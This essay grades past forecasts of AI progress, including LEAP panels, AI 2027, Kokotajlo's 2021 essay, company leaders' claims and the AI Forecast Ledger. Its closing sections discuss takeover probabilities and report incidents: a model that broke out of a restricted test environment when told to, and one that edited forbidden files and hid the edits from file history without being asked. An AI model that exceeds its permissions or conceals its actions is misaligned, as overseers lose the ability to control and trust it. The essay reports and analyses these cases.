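The LEAP experts came closer on the share of work done with AI. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a prediction market question, quotes their forecasts as 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The public expected 10% in 2030. Todd puts the actual figure for the end of 2025 at 5.7%, so the experts' first forecast was too low.

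But LEAP had told its panelists that the level in November 2024 was 2%. The researchers behind that number later revised it to somewhere between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts thought they were predicting that AI use would double in a year. If the 5.7% comes from a comparable measurement, the growth from the revised midpoint was

5.7 ÷ 4.1 − 1 = 39%

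They underestimated the level and overestimated the growth. The revised range is wide enough to include the 5.7%, so the data are consistent with no growth.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up best so far. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. This forecast was easy to get right because it only required things to stay roughly as they were. It is too early to settle LEAP's riskier forecasts about jobs. The median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that the existing trend implied.

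An older tournament shows a similar split. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The underestimates of AI's abilities therefore go back several years. The record on economic forecasts is less consistent, because forecasters have recently been far too low on AI companies' revenue but about right on jobs and growth.

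One reason may be that each of these is limited by something different. A lab can raise a test score as soon as it has a better model. To raise revenue, it also needs customers, but a software company can sign up millions of them without building anything in their offices. Employment changes only after thousands of employers have reorganized their work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion.

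### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found that only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, by a small amount.

Todd chose the questions and graded himself. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow supports his view. He does report his own misses. Of the rough figures he gave in March 2025 for the end of 2026, he counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. Of his later forecasts, three fell within the ranges he had given and two were much too slow.

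He gives two reasons for the misses. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to expect a score of 10% to reach only 12%.

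Superforecasters don't always rank below experts. Their dates for METR's time horizon were earlier than the experts' and look closer to the truth. But they were too slow in predicting AI's progress in forecasting, their own field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a LEAP survey from early 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their group's score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity falls slightly short of beating the group's score, but it arrived well before 2028.

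A more general problem is that Todd published his comparison ten weeks before the end of 2026. Several of the forecasts he graded were for the highest score or revenue by December 31. Before that date, results can show that such a forecast was too low but not that it was too high, so grading early makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. The problem is even worse for LEAP's 2030 forecasts.

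The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because every question had the same deadline and the graders waited until then. Of its seven numerical forecasts, two were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of those ranges contained it. This is a good result because it is close to 80%, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the answer.

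The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong when applied to people who already expected fast progress, at least over a single year. It holds up better for the wider groups. The results of the remaining forecasts won't change an error of 28 years on a mathematics problem, or of four years on FrontierMath.

### From a missed benchmark to a date for AGI

If experts were wrong by four years about a mathematics test, it's tempting to take four years off their date for AGI, or to divide it by some factor. Suppose an invented panelist said in 2025 that AI would reach a certain test score in five years and AGI in 25 years, by 2050. AI reaches the score in one year. She could revise her date for AGI in at least three ways:

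| What she concludes from the miss | New date for AGI |
|---|---|
| All AI progress is five times as fast as she thought | 2030 |
| AI is four years ahead, and the remaining steps will take as long as she thought | 2046 |
| The test has little to do with the remaining obstacles | 2050 |

The test score fits all three conclusions. To choose between them, she needs to know what obstacles remain and whether AI is also overcoming them faster than expected. If she thinks the main obstacle is reliability on long, messy projects, she can learn little from a record in mathematics. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose problems have clear feedback and few things going on at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score on the benchmark doesn't mean AI can automate that research.

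Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil's dates are much later, and a crucial reason is that he considers benchmarks a weaker sign of progress toward AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the group with later dates did slightly better by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of results therefore gave readers no reason to prefer either group's dates.

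Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks and for broader milestones don't shift by the same amount, or always in the same direction. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for the average task moved one year earlier, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the dates for most tasks moved later, but the date for HLMI moved slightly earlier. Grace and colleagues also tried a third method, asking researchers how far their own field had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolating from that rate. This gave a median estimate of 19 years, compared with 24 when they asked directly about HLMI and 93 for full automation of labor.

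A surprising result should still change a forecast. If AI had stalled at 40% on FrontierMath, skeptics would reasonably have taken that as evidence for later dates, so a score of 94% is at least weak evidence for earlier ones. It should matter more to people who chose a late date because they believed AI couldn't do original mathematics, as some LEAP panelists argued, than to people whose late date depends on robotics or on employers being slow to adopt AI.

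For a takeover, the link is even weaker, because a test score doesn't measure whether an AI would turn against people or whether people could stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with their concern about long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. A reader therefore can't use these results to find the accurate forecasters and adopt their estimate of the danger.

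The XPT will provide a more direct test in 2030. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave this 1% and experts in the field 9%, though only five such experts answered. If Bostrom does say so, the evidence will favor the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only

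99% ÷ 91% = 1.09 to 1

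## Checking the record of early warnings

Most of the people in those surveys and panels expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Several of the field's founders had made the opposite mistake decades earlier, and people who doubt today's warnings like to quote them. These are some of the best-known early dates:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
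| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", people will have largely solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence | About 1997 |
| Marvin Minsky, quoted in *Life*, 1970 | In three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 |
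| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years", people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "Within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 |

Simon, Newell and Minsky helped found AI research. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing, and Vinge was a mathematician and novelist.

The chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It took 40 years instead of the predicted ten, a pace ratio of 25%.

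The *Life* quotation comes closest to a modern warning that dangerous AI will arrive soon. The article went on to say the machine would educate itself until its powers were "incalculable", and suggested that computers might decide to keep us as pets. But Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is a poor basis for an argument.

How a reader grades Vinge's forecast depends on which of his statements they use. He wrote in 1993 that the human era would end shortly after thirty years were up, and that deadline has passed. But he also wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 hasn't arrived yet.

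Along with his forecast, Hinton advised that people "should stop training radiologists now", according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Following that advice would have been a mistake, because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023 and there is still a shortage. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had meant only reading images and had been wrong about the timing.

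Machines still can't do all the work that people do, so every forecast of human-level AI whose deadline has passed is wrong, however careful the forecaster was. A list of old forecasts can't contain a success. It can give a baseline, though. The field dates from about 1956, which makes 23 periods of three years without human-level AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

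(0 + 1) ÷ (23 + 2) = 4%

Someone who knew nothing about AI except how long the field has existed would give it about a 4% chance of reaching human level in the next three years. A forecaster who says 50% needs present-day evidence to justify the higher figure.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Famous quotations are a bad sample because people remember the ones that look silly. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a bigger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), starting from 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people tend to expect human-level AI just before their own deaths.

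Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but Katja Grace noticed in 2016 that their published data didn't record who was an expert. They had misread a column about something else, and they agreed that it was an error. When AI Impacts reworked the data, it found that people who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. It also found that the handful of predictions from before 1980 had shorter horizons than later ones, while predictions from before and after 2000 had similar horizons.

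A habit of saying "about twenty years" could also explain the midpoints of the large surveys and panels. Twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody will check whether the speaker was right. But it can't explain the warnings of 2026, whose deadlines are one to three years away.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a story about each year from 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him. These are some of its claims:

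| Prediction | Year in the essay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn enough to recover their training costs within a year or so | 2023 | Right |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Two years early, in 2022 |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | About right |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Excitement about chatbots begins to fade | 2024 | Wrong |
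| Letting models work longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
| AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy well | 2025 | Three years early, in 2022 |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps | By 2026 | Mostly wrong |
| AI assistants finally become useful | 2026 | Right |

A separate post, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), grades 35 predictions for the first three years. It counts 19 as right, nine as partly right or ambiguous and seven as wrong, though the post's own totals contain an adding mistake. The share that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much. The technical predictions did better than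 the social ones, and the grader thought the essay's predictions about AI were, if anything, too modest.

Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for these claims, so nobody can compute a Brier score. He also says he got "kind of lucky" with the exact years. Still, most people in 2021 expected nothing like this, and the essay's sequence from text predictors to chatbots to agents was correct.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his earlier essay should make readers trust *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the essay but covers more technological changes, including AI that learns continuously and AI that takes over AI research. Kokotajlo worked out the changes in the earlier essay by asking what the obvious next step was, a method that may work less well when AI is choosing the steps.

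### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues told its story through OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever real company is in the lead.

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The leaders were within about two months of each other |
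| Training AI to write code also makes it a good hacker | Late 2025 | Right by April 2026 at the latest |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months |
| The largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The last figure surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning a year's revenue at the current rate, had reached $65 billion by the end of July. The scenario's figure, also annualized, was therefore too low by more than two fifths, two months before its date. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he compared, although it was meant to describe unusually fast progress.

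Predictions are easier to grade generously when they concern events that are hard to quantify. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with Anthropic's dealings with the US government. In the scenario, the leading company works closely with the Pentagon and sidelines some "AI safety sympathizers" on its staff. In February 2026, the Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on how its models could be used. FutureSearch counts this as a parallel because in both cases the government's side treats concern about safety as disloyalty. A stricter grader would say the scenario got the relationship backwards. FutureSearch notes that OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, fits the scenario better.

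FutureSearch's opinion is useful because its forecasters gave the most cautious dates in the research behind *AI 2027*. In April 2026, after a year of events that they found "scarily close" to the *AI 2027* story, they moved their date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

### Where the 70% to 90% comes from

AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from 65% in February. The forecasters calculate a pace ratio for each measure and average them.

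A reader can do a rough version for two rows of the table, starting the clock in April 2025, when the scenario came out. The $500 billion valuation was due after two months and took six:

2 ÷ 6 = 33%

The $38 billion in revenue was due after 17 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was already at $47 billion in May 2026, so it took 13 months at most:

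17 ÷ 13 = 131%

The two measures average 82%, which is within the published range, but neither is close to 82% itself. A single pace figure can therefore hide that some things are happening much faster than in the story and others much more slowly.

The choice of measures also affects the result. Between February and August the forecasters dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. Progress on SWE-bench had been slow, so some of the rise from 65% may come from the change in the list. The blog Second Thoughts criticized the February figure because benchmark scores and data centers raised the average, while the speedup AI gives to research, which matters most for the rest of the story, was at only 17% of the predicted pace. Part of the forecasters' defense is that they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the story, which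 makes its growth look slow.

Their biggest miss was on public attention. They expected people to name AI as a major issue, but the survey they used showed no increase. They now wonder whether they should have chosen a different one, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago. But they picked the survey themselves, and people who work on AI all day are badly placed to judge how prominent it is to the public. Public attention has little effect on how fast AI improves, so a reader who cares only about dates can ignore this measure.

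By November the research speedup had gone from the worst measure to one of the best. *AI 2027* has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speedup of 1.7x from METR's report and said this was ahead of the scenario. That sounds wrong, but their 1.7x seems to cover all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If half of progress comes from better algorithms, Cotra's formula gives a speedup for the algorithms alone of

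1 + 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4

Although the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on one inferred number, it is a year or more behind on time horizons. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, a central version of the scenario's model has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought six hours was on track. Getting from six to 120 hours takes 4.3 doublings. METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well, which may explain some of the gap.

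### Misses in both directions

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland collected his and Kokotajlo's past forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
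| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2025, Kokotajlo still predicted 2027. A year later he predicted the end of 2030, so his forecast slipped by almost four years in one year. That is what skeptics mean when they say AGI is always a few years off. Over a longer period, though, the dates moved earlier. Lifland's went from 2060 to 2031 in about four years, partly because he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

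The record has some weak points. Lifland inferred a few of the oldest figures from other statements. For example, Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 comes from a forecast that gave a 30% chance by 2040. The entry for November 2020 was a forecast of the "point of no return", which could come well before or after AGI.

The second miss was in the other direction. The project's August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7x speedup that the forecasters inferred in November, though this counts as a miss only if their inference is right.

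How Lifland handled his models' errors shows how hard it is to learn from a miss. In 2025 he set his date for a superhuman coder later than the model's, to allow for mistakes he didn't know about. By August 2026 he was glad he had, and he moved his dates later again for the same reason, though by less, but three months later the model's forecast of progress turned out to be too slow.

Forecasters who are sometimes too early and sometimes too late are probably not choosing dates just to cause alarm. But their dates are unstable, so if this group gives a new date one year away, it could easily change by more than a year before the deadline.

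### Company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". The deadline was therefore September 2025. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how anyone should count it, and the answer depends on both:

| What someone counts | AI's share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's teams added to shared projects, as estimated by Redwood Research | About 50% | October 2025 |
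| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | October 2025 |
| Anthropic's code, according to the company | 70% to 90% | January 2026 |
| Microsoft's code, according to its chief executive | About 30% | April 2025 |
| Python functions by US programmers on the site GitHub | About 29% | Study from January 2026 |

The first two rows come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and the others from Fortune (2026). Amodei's forecast was far off if he meant the whole software industry, and too early if he meant Anthropic. Redwood Research took the middle of his range, four and a half months, as his median and expected the actual time to be nine to 15 months, a pace ratio of 30% to 50%.

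Amodei made the miss worse by denying it. In October he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first statement. Redwood Research concluded that readers shouldn't rely much on his offhand remarks and should instead wait for figures in official documents that explain how the company counted.

The prediction also matters less than it sounds. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. Even if the prediction had come true on time, it would not have meant that AI had nearly automated programming.

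In his next sentence, Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. People often quote this without the "may", which turns a possibility into a forecast. Mark Zuckerberg hedged too. *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (Michigan Public, 2025) quotes him predicting that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within about a year. Nobody can grade that prediction without a way to measure AI's share of development.

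Anthropic also made a much bigger claim in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes part of the definition, which requires AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". As of December 2026, the claim is still open. This autumn's mathematical results are strong evidence for one discipline, but a fair assessment would also need evidence from biology and engineering.

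Todd credits Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025. Almost everyone else was wrong, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is weak evidence about Schmidt's other forecasts, but Marcus's record as a skeptic should include this dismissal.

### The AI Forecast Ledger

The AI Forecast Ledger is a website that grades well-known predictions about AI. In September 2026 it listed 11 predictions and had settled five of them, one as a hit and four as misses. A reader could easily quote this as "only 20% of AI predictions come true".

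The sample can't support that conclusion. The Ledger picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold. Five predictions are also too few. Even if such predictions came true half the time, a set of five would include at most one hit about 19% of the time.

The individual grades have problems too. The Ledger grades Hinton's remark by whether the number of radiologists fell, although he was predicting how well AI would perform. Its main measurement is a projection of the number of radiologists from 2023 to 2055, which can't show what had happened by 2021. The Ledger gives Sam Altman a miss on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, but he wrote only that "we may see" the first ones do so. Elon Musk's miss is fairer, because he said in March 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the following year, and it clearly wasn't.

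The Ledger's one hit is its strangest entry, because it credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a prediction he didn't make, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a bet with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said only that the chance was at least 16%, while Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer, and the evidence favors him by at least two to one. Christiano, who warned in 2026 of a takeover within three years, had earlier underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

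Two AI models check AI Forecast Ledger's verdicts without seeing each other's answers. This can catch mistakes in applying a rule, but both models can apply a rule correctly and still give a misleading grade if the rule doesn't match what the person said. The list of predictions, which had 12 entries in the August issue, can also change. The Ledger's percentages aren't worth quoting, but the site is useful for finding quotations, dates and archived sources, and it publishes a history of its changes.

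### From capability to takeover

Every prediction graded so far is about what AI can do, what companies earn or how people react. No AI takeover has ever happened, so graders can't learn what people who correctly warn of one have in common.

Some warnings can't be graded even after their deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, saying that humanity has "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. If people are still in charge at the end of 2027, he may have been wrong, or the time to decide may have run out without anyone noticing.

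A forecaster's record on capabilities can still be useful for part of a takeover forecast. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that AI capable of a takeover will exist by the end of 2029, and a 10% chance that such AI would take over by then. Multiplying the two gives 2%. A forecaster with an excellent record on AI progress puts the same two chances at 60% and 50%, which gives 30%. If the reader is so impressed that she adopts his figure for the capability, her own estimate becomes

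60% × 10% = 6%

The record has tripled her estimate, but it's still only a fifth of his. To get to 30%, she would also have to accept his view of what the AI would do, and his record on benchmarks and revenue is little evidence for that. A bad record is limited in the same way. Amodei's missed date for coding is a reason to expect AI capabilities later, but not a reason to change the 10%. Redwood Research's post rejects his claim but also gives about a 20% chance that AI systems "literally take over the world within 10 years".

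Predictions about how AI systems behave come closest to testing the second figure. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay correctly predicted that in 2025 researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by betraying people, and that everyone would then argue about the confusing results. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless a user had provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible counterexample, since users had prompted only some of the behavior. If it is one, *AI 2027* was too optimistic about such incidents.

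These cases are few, and most of them show AI misbehaving in tests or in conversation. FutureSearch describes a stronger one from April 2026. Researchers put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a restricted environment and told it to try to break out. It combined four security flaws, reached the internet and emailed one of the researchers. Because it had been told to escape, this is evidence of ability. In a separate test, the model found a way to edit files it wasn't allowed to change and then, without being asked, hid the edits from the file history.
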